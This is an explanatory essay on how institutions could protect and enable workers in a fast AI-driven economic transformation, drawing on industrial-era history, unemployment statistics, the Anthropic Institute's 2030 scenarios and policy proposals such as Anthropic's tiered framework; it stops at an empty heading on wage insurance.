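# What institutions should protect and enable in a fast AI-driven economic transformation

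## The question and its background

Economists, political theorists and AI researchers have begun to ask which institutions a society would need if artificial intelligence (AI) changed its economy within a decade, and what those institutions should do. Much planning treats this as a question about unemployment, in which the state supports people who lose their jobs to AI until they find others. Critics reply that replacing lost wages would not by itself replace the other things that jobs provide. Taxes on pay supply a large part of public revenue, workers who can walk out can bargain, and a person's occupation often determines how other people treat them.

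### Terms

An institution is a lasting set of rules together with the bodies that apply them, such as a court, a tax system, a trade union or a property right. Institutions protect people by keeping them from losing something they have, and enable people by making it possible for them to do something they otherwise could not.

The same institution can both protect and enable, as limited liability does. In early Victorian Britain, anyone who put money into an ordinary business partnership could lose their house and savings if it failed, because creditors could pursue each partner for its debts. Acts of Parliament in 1855 and 1856 let companies register with limited liability, so that shareholders could lose only the sum they had committed. This protects shareholders' homes and enables thousands of strangers to pool their money in a steelworks that no single family could finance. However, creditors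 now bear any losses beyond the shareholders' stake. The instruction to "protect people" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which people, and at whose expense.

Transformative AI is AI that changes growth, wages and the role of human work as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a research agenda from 2024, take this kind of definition from Holden Karnofsky, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, and stress that the change would be much faster than industrialisation. The definition is based on effects, so a system that matched human intelligence in every test could still fail to qualify if people made little use of it. Some writers prefer a numerical threshold, such as growth of 30% a year, which would double an economy in under three years, or AI that can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. Brynjolfsson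 and colleagues think counting tasks is flawed because people take up new tasks as machines take over old ones. Machines have probably taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did for a living in 1800, yet most adults still work.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest, the capital share, goes to owners of assets. Pay can rise even when the labour share falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60. If AI doubles output to 200 while the labour share drops to 40%, workers receive 80 and are better off, though owners gain far more. If the share drops to 20%, workers receive 40 and are worse off, despite the doubled output. Much of the disagreement about AI and wages is about which of these two cases is more likely.

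Displacement is the loss of a job, or of tasks within a job, to AI. For example, a translator who spends the day correcting machine drafts no longer writes the first draft but still has the job, perhaps at lower pay.

### How institutions followed industrialisation

The usual precedent is the Industrial Revolution, when effective protections for workers came decades after the factories. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford, in Derbyshire, in 1771. Parliament passed its first factory law in 1802, to protect apprentices in textile mills, but left enforcement to unpaid local visitors, and mill owners largely ignored it. Parliament did not create a paid inspectorate until 1833. In 1847, 76 years after the Cromford mill opened, it limited the working day of women and young people in textile mills to ten hours.

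Unions had a harder start. Parliament banned workers' combinations in 1799 and 1800, lifted the ban in 1824, and gave unions a secure legal footing only in the 1870s. Social insurance, under which workers, employers and the state pay into a common fund against illness, injury, old age or unemployment, began in Germany with three laws passed between 1883 and 1889. Britain introduced national health and unemployment insurance in 1911. The United States had no federal old-age or unemployment insurance until 1935, when Congress also required most private employers to bargain with the unions their workers chose. American antitrust law, which forbids firms to monopolise a market, dates from 1890, and the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of the oil company Standard Oil in 1911.

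The order of these dates matters as much as the delay. British investors got limited liability more than half a century before British workers got unemployment insurance. By the best-known estimates, British wages also grew more slowly than output per worker for much of the early period, so the generations who lived through the change often did not gain from it.

The precedent is also weak because it dates from a period when labour was becoming scarce. Korinek's research summary *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024) explains why industrialisation eventually raised wages. Before it, land was the scarce input: population grew to the limit of what the land could feed, and labour was cheap. Factories and machines could multiply without that limit, so the workers who ran them became the scarce input, and living standards in advanced economies rose about twentyfold. If AI and robots can do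 what workers do, firms can multiply labour as well, and it stops being scarce. Factory law, unions and social insurance all developed while employers needed more and more people. Nobody has yet seen whether such institutions can arise, or last, when employers need fewer.

### Where things stand in late 2026

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as purchases and negotiations on someone's behalf, are improving fast, though unevenly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the longest tasks a model can complete, based on how long each task takes a human. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original measure doubled every four months, or eightfold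 in a year. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports that a United Nations scientific panel put the doubling time for the complexity of AI tasks at four to seven months.

The same models do worse where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models tasks drawn from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. According to Newsroom America, part of the reason is that developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can mark the answer, as in mathematics and coding. A computer cannot quickly mark a choice of research direction. Many paid jobs mix both kinds of work, which makes it hard to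 infer job displacement from a chart of AI capabilities.

Use is wide and mostly shallow. More than a billion people talk to an AI system every week, as UN News (2026) reported in July. For firms, the answer depends heavily on the question:

| Who measured it | What counted as use | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, October 2026 | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | About 21% of firms with 5–9 staff, 41% of those with 250 or more |
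| Ramp, a corporate-spending platform, September 2026 | Paying an AI company | More than half |
| Survey of executives in four countries, early 2026 | Actively using AI | 69% |

The Census figures come from *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), which notes that the Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 and that this explains part of the jump from earlier figures. Ramp's index, described in the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), covers firms whose spending Ramp can see, and it misses free tools. The executive survey is reported in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). The average time executives themselves spend using AI, 1.5 hours a week, may be its more informative figure. Individuals seem to be ahead of their employers in adopting AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found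 that about 41% of people surveyed in November 2025 used generative AI for work, while only about 18% of firms reported using AI at the end of that year.

Investment, by contrast, is very large. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) reports economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that building data centres, power systems and chips will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That averages 3.63% of US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what the economy produces in a year), a larger share than the railway, highway or telecoms booms took.

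The data-centre boom has so far raised American GDP very little. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy with and without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that about three quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which add nothing to domestic output, so the boom raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Rising share prices also made households richer and more willing to spend, and including that effect brings the figure to about 0.6%.

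Those figures capture the effect of building AI, while the effect of using it would show up in productivity, where Furman finds the signs "debatable and not large". CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares two measures for the year to early 2026. Output per hour grew by roughly 2.5%, but a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that strips out the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder grew by 0.07%. One year is a short period for such a noisy series, but Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also conclude that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. They find small and mixed effects on the labour market and expect most of the transition to come later.

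By the definition above, transformative AI has not arrived. AI's small effect on the statistics so far could mean that it will never amount to much, or that it is very powerful but most firms have only just begun to use it. If new institutions take anything like as long to develop as they did in the nineteenth century, waiting until the data show which is true would mean starting too late.

### How economists took up the question

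Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise that worry about timing throughout their 2024 agenda. They argue that institutions, skills and economic models are all falling behind the technology, and that the social changes may come slowly at first and then suddenly. Seven of their sixteen questions concern growth, innovation, wages and inequality. Others are about how AI will interact with social safety nets, how it might shift political power, and how people could keep a sense of worth if paid work mattered less. They propose indicators to watch, including the labour share, and expect no single threshold to mark the change.

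The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of American economists, published a volume on AI in 2019, when most systems did one narrow thing well. The successor to that volume came out of a conference at Stanford in September 2025. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recount that the organisers asked contributors to suspend disbelief and assume that millions of AI systems exist, each at least as able as the brightest people and ten to a hundred times faster, then work out what follows in their own fields.

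The resulting volume, NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, contains sixteen studies that differ in their concerns and conclusions. Ben Jones argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and the pace of adoption would hold innovation back even if intelligence were unlimited. Pascual Restrepo models a long run in which the labour share approaches zero although people still do some work. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood address the fiscal consequence by proposing that governments first shift taxes from labour to consumption and later tax autonomous AI systems. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh argue that lawmakers designed contract law and market oversight for human traders and would have to redesign them for AI agents. Betsey Stevenson asks where people would find meaning.

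The NBER volume assumes that the technology arrives, so it cannot show how likely that is. It models what might happen to wages, taxes and markets, but NBER rules bar its contributors from recommending policies. It leaves open which institutions to build and for whose benefit.

### Six positions and three questions

On that there are at least six positions. They overlap, and a person can hold several at once.

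1. Institutions should carry workers from one job to the next, with retraining, help in finding work and partial replacement of lost pay, because new jobs will keep appearing.
2. Everyone should have a claim on what AI produces, as a regular payment or as an owner of assets, so that income no longer depends on having work to sell.
3. People should keep their leverage, which is the ability to impose a cost on firms or the state by withholding something these need, such as work, taxes or consent.
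4. Workers should keep their social standing and have a say in how employers use AI, since a cheque from the government supplies neither.
5. Governments should make it easier to build, compete and trade, so that the gains reach people as cheaper goods, new firms and new kinds of exchange.
6. Societies should build better tools of trust and collective decision, so that people can check claims, make agreements that hold and settle disputes in an economy full of AI agents.

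Defenders of the different answers disagree on three questions. The first is whether rights and transfers would survive if the economy needed less human work. Someone who thinks they would can be content with a guaranteed income, while someone who thinks governments keep such promises only to people they need will want to secure leverage first. The second is whether income is enough, or whether people who lose their work lose something that money does not replace. The third is whether institutions can change in time and, if they cannot, whether they should set the pace at which AI enters the economy.

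## What the unemployment rate shows and what it leaves out

Governments that plan for AI usually begin with unemployment, for good reasons. Statistics offices publish the rate every month, so a government can see a rise soon after it starts. A rise is plainly harmful, because people lose income they were counting on. Governments already run programmes that respond to it, such as unemployment insurance, job centres and retraining grants, and central banks can cut interest rates. A planner who expects AI to destroy jobs therefore knows what to watch and which budgets to increase. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has grouped its policy proposals by how severe the disruption turns out to be.

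The unemployment rate misses some hardship. American statisticians count a person as unemployed only if they have no job, could start one, and have looked for one in the past four weeks. If 100 people are working or looking for work, and five of them have no job, the rate is 5%. If one of the five gives up looking, the rate falls to four in 99, or about 4%, although nobody has found work. Someone who loses a well-paid job and takes another at half the pay does not count as unemployed.

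### What a job supplies besides pay

Even a perfect count of jobs would leave out some of what people and governments get from them, including public revenue. Income and payroll taxes bring in more than four fifths of American federal revenue, and most of that comes from pay. If pay fell relative to profits, a government could run short of money even with everyone in work.

Jobs also give workers bargaining power. Employees who threaten to leave or strike can win better terms if replacing them would be slow or expensive. If AI makes replacement cheap, they lose that power while they still have their jobs. Some theorists think ordinary people's political influence depends partly on the same power.

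Many jobs train the next generation as a by-product. Clients pay for a junior lawyer to review hundreds of routine contracts, and the junior lawyer learns from this work how to negotiate difficult ones. A law firm that gives the routine reviews to AI may keep all its senior lawyers, so unemployment among lawyers barely changes. The shortage of lawyers who can negotiate difficult contracts appears fifteen years later, when the senior lawyers retire.

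Work gives people status, company and a routine as well as income. Gabriel (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, reviewed research on unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses. How well people do without paid work depends on whether they chose to stop, whether they can get its other benefits elsewhere, such as through volunteering, and what customs and safety nets surround them. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, whether or not they wanted to stop.

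Finally, workers have some say in what gets produced and how. A hospital that wants to send patients home sooner needs its nurses to cooperate, and they can object if they think the plan is unsafe. If software handles discharges, the hospital no longer needs their cooperation.

### How the Anthropic Institute's model works

Unemployment can also be a poor guide to pay and the division of income, even in a model built to predict unemployment. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled the American economy up to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic. They treat the economy as a large collection of tasks. Reviewing contracts is a task, and each contract reviewed is one instance. A worker or capital (machines, software and computing power) performs each instance. AI can automate an instance, so that capital performs it, or augment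 it, so that a worker performs it more productively.

Three numbers determine how much AI raises productivity. *m* is the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect. *d* is the share of occasions when people doing those tasks use AI. *a* is the productivity gain when they do, on a logarithmic scale. In the middle scenario, *m* is 0.30 and *d* is 0.40 by 2030, so people use AI for 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of the economy's work. With *a* at 0.45, AI makes that work about 57% more productive. Multiplying all three by labour's 60% share of income gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, a rise of about 3% in what the economy produces from the same labour and capital.

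Workers and owners of capital then divide this gain. To a first approximation, with both changes in percentage terms:

0.6 × change in wages + 0.4 × change in the price of capital = 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*

Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by only 3% for each 1% rise in the price of using capital. Under this assumption, that price rises by 4.6% and wages rise by 1.9%. If firms could build data centres and buy equipment without bidding up their cost, the price of using capital would not change and wages would rise by about 5.5%.

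The model divides workers into two groups. About 62% are in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), the only ones whose tasks AI affects. The rest, such as builders and electricians, benefit because demand for their work rises as the economy gets richer. A displaced office worker can look for a job in either group but has trouble switching between them. In normal times, a search outside the worker's own group has 17% of the weight of one inside it. This drops to 8% in the middle scenario and 4% in the most disruptive one, because a software engineer cannot quickly become an electrician.

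Pay in cognitive jobs also adjusts slowly. Each year it closes half the gap between its current level and the level at which every cognitive worker would have a job. In the meantime, employers lay off people they would have kept at lower pay. Unemployment therefore comes from both slow pay cuts and slow job searches.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues worked through three scenarios without assigning probabilities to them. The scenarios make different assumptions about how much AI can do, how widely people use it, how much of its use is automation, and how hard it is for workers to change occupations.

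| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's work done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
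| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The unemployment rate is most misleading in the substantial scenario. It reaches 4.6%, which was also the American average in 2007, when few people thought the labour market needed help. Meanwhile, the labour share falls by four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. Americans expect roughly this future. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 adults about AI's abilities, use and effects, and ran the complete sets of answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6% higher and unemployment of 4.6%.

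In the extreme scenario, unemployment would be higher than in any year after the 2008 financial crisis, so the unemployment rate would make the problem obvious. But that result depends on how quickly pay adjusts. When Korinek and colleagues reran the scenario with fully flexible pay, cognitive unemployment was only 2.6%, lower than it would be without AI, because cognitive wages had fallen by 42%. With very rigid pay, cognitive wages rose by 2.8% and cognitive unemployment reached 24%. Full flexibility is unrealistic, since employers rarely cut anyone's nominal pay, but the same technology can produce mass unemployment or almost none, and cognitive workers lose heavily in both cases.

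### Where the extra income goes

A simple calculation from the paper's rounded figures shows who gains in the extreme scenario. Let GDP without AI be 1. Workers then receive 0.60 and owners of capital 0.40. With AI, GDP is 1.32 and the labour share is 45%:

- Workers receive 0.45 × 1.32 = 0.594, slightly less than before.
- Owners of capital receive 0.55 × 1.32 = 0.726, about 81% more than before.

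In the model's unrounded results, labour income is 0.5% above its no-AI level and capital income is 81.4% above it. The economy produces a third more, but workers as a group receive almost none of the increase.

The average wage in the table rises by 9.7%, but it covers only people who still have jobs. With unemployment at 11.9% instead of 3.8%, about 8% fewer people are in work, which cancels the effect of the rise on total pay. Total pay falls by 31% in cognitive occupations and rises by nearly the same amount of money in other occupations.

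The gains are large enough to compensate the workers who lose income. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income to its no-AI level and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. But no government has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

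The tax system could make the transfer harder to fund. Suppose, for illustration, that a government taxes labour income at 25% and capital income at 15%. Without AI, it collects 21% of GDP. In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by 32% but revenue rises by only 23%, so the government collects 19.5% of GDP when it needs another 9% of GDP. It could close the gap by raising taxes on capital, but it would have to change the law first.

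Workers' losses could be harder to compensate if AI is less capable. Korinek and colleagues tried a variant in which AI is only as capable and widely used as in the substantial scenario, but mostly replaces people, creates no new tasks for them, and runs into a shortage of capital. GDP rises by 7.2%, while labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of what GDP would be without AI. Restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84% of the economy's gain.

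The supply of capital matters just as much in the extreme scenario. If the capital stock grows by only 1% for each 1% rise in its price, the average wage is 9.2% below its no-AI level instead of 9.7% above it. If capital is unlimited at the old price, the average wage rises by 30%. People who want workers to share in the gains therefore have reason to care how easily firms can build power stations and data centres, which discussions of unemployment policy rarely cover.

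### What the model leaves out

Of the many omissions Korinek and colleagues list, political economy is the most important for the choice of institutions. Their model can show that a transfer of 9% of GDP is affordable, but not whether voters would support it, owners of capital would block it, or workers with less bargaining power could insist on it. They say the question of which institutions could spread the gains is beyond their framework.

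Several other omissions may make the scenarios too mild. In the model, robots do not improve, so builders and electricians are safe until 2030. Spending cuts by displaced workers do not put other people out of work. AI speeds up research only slightly, because the model leaves out some of the ways better AI could produce still better AI. Office workers who change occupation immediately earn the full wage in the new one, whereas in reality displaced workers who find new jobs typically lose 10 to 20% of their pay. On the other hand, capital in the model never gets better at the tasks it did before AI, and improvements there could raise growth and help sustain the labour share.

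Two more simplifications affect how to interpret the unemployment rate. Everyone in an occupational group earns the same wage, so the model cannot show a specialist's pay falling towards a beginner's. Displaced workers also keep looking until they find a job, so none drop out of the unemployment statistics by giving up.

### Pay may fall before jobs disappear

In *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), a Google DeepMind essay, Imas, Koh and Legg consider the differences between specialists that the Anthropic Institute's model leaves out. They argue that the usual tests of AI are misleading because these tests compare one AI system with one person, while firms compete as teams. In an example from their working paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), twelve specialists each have one of two skills. They produce 59.5 units in total when they work in single-skill firms and 165.3 when they form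 two mixed firms of six.

This suggests why pay could fall before employment does. A specialist is valuable to a team that lacks the specialist's skill and cannot easily get it elsewhere. Once AI offers a passable version of that skill, the team can manage without any particular specialist, so it can pay the specialist less without dismissing anyone. Imas concluded that AI's effects will probably appear in wages before they appear in employment or market structure. The essay's other main conclusion is that economists should track how well AI agents work together, which most tests do not measure.

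A Chinese news report on the paper, Xinzhiyuan's *Zero layoffs, but experts' pay falls 30% first* (2026), describes a model in which experts' pay drops as soon as AI matches the average person, even if no firm lays anyone off. Once AI beats every human expert at individual skills, top programmers earn a fraction of their peak pay. Coordinators, who had scored worst on individual tests, are then the best paid. The model is a small, stylised economy, so the order of events is more useful than the 30% figure.

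In the NBER volume, Restrepo (2025) applies the same logic to the extreme case in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. Wages then settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker, so the unemployment rate could be low even as the labour share approaches zero.

### The China shock

The United States has already been through an economic shock that barely showed in the national unemployment rate. Imports from China grew quickly in the 1990s and faster still after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Cheap imports helped consumers everywhere, but they especially hurt towns that made furniture, clothing or toys. National unemployment averaged 4.0% in 2000 and 4.6% in 2007, so the country as a whole looked healthy.

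In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets and compared those whose industries faced more Chinese competition with those that faced less. Local factories might have been failing for other reasons, so the economists used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the growth in US imports from China that came from China's rising productivity.

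For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of an area's working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Other local employers did not make up for the lost jobs. The share who were unemployed rose by about 0.22 points, while the share neither working nor looking for work rose by about 0.55 points. Roughly 70% of the lost employment therefore never appeared as unemployment, even locally. Autor, Dorn and Hanson attribute about a quarter of the national decline in manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition.

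Wages and labour force participation in the exposed areas stayed low for more than a decade because people did not move. Stout (2025), in *AI’s Labor Impact Will Emerge from the Institutions that Govern Its Use*, points out that Americans had been moving between states less and less since the 1980s and that retraining programmes were weak. Stout blames these institutions rather than trade itself, and expects AI to do less harm because early studies found that it helps less experienced workers most. That hope is reasonable, but a tool that lets beginners perform like experts may also give employers a reason to pay experts less.

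The parallel is limited because Chinese imports hit particular places, while AI affects occupations that exist in almost every city. Any decline might therefore be concentrated in an occupation, or in an age group within one, rather than in a furniture town, and a national average could hide it.

### The labour market in late 2026

The unemployment rate can fall even when employers are cutting jobs. In November 2026, American employers cut 6,000 jobs, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people that month (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Over the year, the labour force shrank by a million.

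Economists disagree about what this means. Rainey quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called the report "awesomely strong" because most people who want work already have it. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says that with net immigration near zero, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. Neither explanation involves AI, and the shrinking labour force is not evidence that AI has pushed people out of it. AI may be adding jobs for now, since Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturing add 13,000 jobs in November.

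Pay looks weaker than employment. Rainey reports that hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so an average hour's pay bought slightly less. That fits the prediction that wages will change before employment does, but prices have often risen faster than pay for reasons unrelated to AI.

The labour share is also low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% for the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. This measure covers less of the economy than the 60% in the Anthropic Institute's model, so the two levels are not comparable. The labour share began falling long before generative AI, which makes it hard to tell how much AI has contributed to the decline.

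The strongest sign of displacement so far is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same jobs were largely unaffected. Firms adjusted mainly through employment rather than pay, whereas Imas and colleagues predict that pay will adjust first. One possible explanation is that firms find it easier to stop hiring beginners than to cut the pay of current staff. Another is that technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which would have hurt young programmers even without AI.

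Other researchers found almost no effect from AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven AI-exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They ruled out average effects larger than 1% on either. But their data end in 2024, before firms had AI agents that could carry out long tasks alone.

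Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as "relatively muted". But the three scenarios in their model barely differ until after 2027, so an unemployment rate of 4% in late 2026 is consistent with all of them, including the one in which nearly a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed by 2030.

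## The case for carrying workers from one job to the next

Most people who lose their work to a machine find other work, but some never recover what they lost. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied American telephone operators between 1920 and 1940, when AT&T installed mechanical switches, city by city, to do the work of the young women who connected local calls. Later generations of young women did as well as before, because demand grew for secretaries, typists and restaurant staff. But women who were already operators when the switches arrived were less likely to have a job ten years later, and those who had one were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation.

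People who want institutions to help workers move from one job to the next expect AI to follow this pattern. The economy created new jobs for younger women without a new social contract, but the operators themselves needed money while they looked for work, help finding it, and compensation for lower pay. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* cites the study to argue for simple remedies.

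Displacement is also the most immediate harm. A falling labour share might strain public finances over a decade, but someone who loses a job has rent to pay the next month. And most displaced people can expect to work again. In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) counted 37.1 million Americans in occupations highly exposed to AI. About 70% of them, 26.5 million, are in jobs whose holders tend to have resources that help them change work, such as savings and transferable skills. Another 6.1 million, many of them clerks and secretaries, have far fewer of these resources, so a government could concentrate its help on them.

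Finally, a government can expand an existing programme faster than it can create a new one. Every American state already has an unemployment insurance office with wage records and the legal authority to pay benefits. A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 would double the duration of benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*.

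Those offices work poorly, though. Almost 75% of unemployed people who might have qualified for benefits in 2022 did not apply, partly because the rules confused them, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* notes that bipartisan commissions have recommended the same basic reforms since 1980. Experts widely agree on these reforms, but that has not been enough to get them adopted.

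### Whether adoption is slow enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that there will be time to adjust. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the building of useful products and from diffusion, in which people and firms reorganise their work around those products. Methods can improve in months, while diffusion can take decades. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came nearly forty years later, after owners had redesigned whole factories around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be even slower where errors are dangerous. They also expect people to keep working as AI improves, spending more of their time specifying tasks for AI systems and supervising the results.

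In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they explain that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. They also object to measuring diffusion by how many people have tried AI. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. In Route Fifty's *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds* (2026), Sam Manning, an economist who helped produce the count of exposed workers, likewise says that technologies like AI take "multiple decades" to deliver their full gains.

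The pace of job loss matters because American employers already lay off or dismiss about 20 million people a year, and most of them find new jobs. Suppose AI eliminated a tenth of the country's roughly 160 million jobs. Over twenty years, that would add 0.8 million losses a year, raising the usual number by 4%. Over three years, it would add 5.3 million a year, raising the usual number by more than a quarter, and most of these workers would have similar skills and apply for the same vacancies.

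The slow spread of AI so far is good evidence about the present. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market in data up to June 2026, when job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people. But the comparison with electricity is weaker for software delivered over the internet. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to use electricity, whereas an AI company can change what millions of people use with one update. AI agents may also do some of the reorganising themselves, by connecting old databases or rewriting old software. If they can, reorganisation, which was the slowest step in earlier transitions, will get faster as AI improves.

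### Anthropic's three tiers

Since nobody knows how fast AI will change the economy, a government could prepare different responses and choose among them as events unfold. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (June 2026) does this for the United States. It starts with better statistics on AI's effects, a small government unit to interpret them, and modern systems for paying benefits. It then matches policies to three levels of unemployment.

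| Unemployment | Aim | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Prepare, and help people change jobs | Wage insurance, training grants tied to employers, easier occupational licensing, tax credits for firms that redeploy staff, investment accounts for all |
| About 10% | Support people through a recession-sized shock | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, help for hard-hit industries, payments to people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job |
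| Above historical peaks | Replace income for a large part of the workforce | Benefits that converge on a common floor, larger wage insurance, publicly funded care and teaching jobs, possibly new taxes and a basic income |

An unemployment rate of 5% looks normal, but workers may still be losing the value of skills they spent years acquiring. Anthropic therefore favours policies that would be useful even if AI turned out to matter little. For example, a nurse or electrician who moves to another state could start work sooner if that state accepted their existing licence. About 24% of American workers hold a licence or certificate.

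At 10%, the emphasis shifts to income. A programme Congress created in 1970 extends benefits when a state's unemployment is high, but it often starts late, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic cites research on the 2008 recession and the pandemic in which longer benefits did little to stop people looking for work.

Anthropic is much less certain about the top tier and says it is not ready to advocate specific policies there. It doubts that payments should stay in proportion to old salaries when displacement lasts for years, so benefits would move towards a common floor. It would also phase out some lower-tier measures, such as a tax credit for keeping staff on. The credit is useful in a temporary slump, but in a permanent one it ties people's income more tightly to jobs that are disappearing.

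In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanies the framework, Anthropic calls high unemployment "the single strongest signal" that much of society is missing out on AI's gains. It also asks governments to watch wages, labour force participation, underemployment and the labour share.

However, Anthropic sets a level only for unemployment. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, the country would remain in the lowest tier despite the fall in the labour share. Even in their extreme scenario, unemployment of 11.9% falls short of the top tier, since the American rate reached 14.8% in April 2020. And if pay were fully flexible, cognitive workers could lose much of their income without triggering anything. A government could fix this by also setting levels for wages and the labour share.

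### Brakes, steers, buffers and shifts

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts, based on what they do rather than how severe the disruption is. Brakes slow the automation of jobs without discouraging the use of AI in general. Illinois, for example, passed laws in 2025 against using AI in place of community-college teachers and mental-health professionals. Steers influence the choices of employers and workers, as when a state trains more nurses or withholds subsidies from firms that replace staff. Buffers, such as unemployment insurance and retraining, limit the harm to people who lose out. Shifts change the role of paid work in society, through a shorter working week or public ownership of some AI wealth.

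Carrying workers between jobs relies mainly on buffers, with some steers. Brookings supports both but warns against relying on training, which does not create good jobs by itself. The United States spends little on training compared with other rich countries and gets a poor return. Tom Perez, a former labour secretary, popularised the phrase "train-and-pray" for courses with no link to a job vacancy.

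Employer benefits also make it harder to change jobs. About half of Americans get health insurance through an employer, so a worker with a sick child may stay in a shrinking industry to keep that coverage. Leadership Now's *Business Plan for America* recommends portable benefits, such as health insurance and pensions that people keep when they change employer or sector. These remove one reason to stay in a declining industry, although someone still has to pay the premiums while a person is between jobs.

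### How wage insurance works

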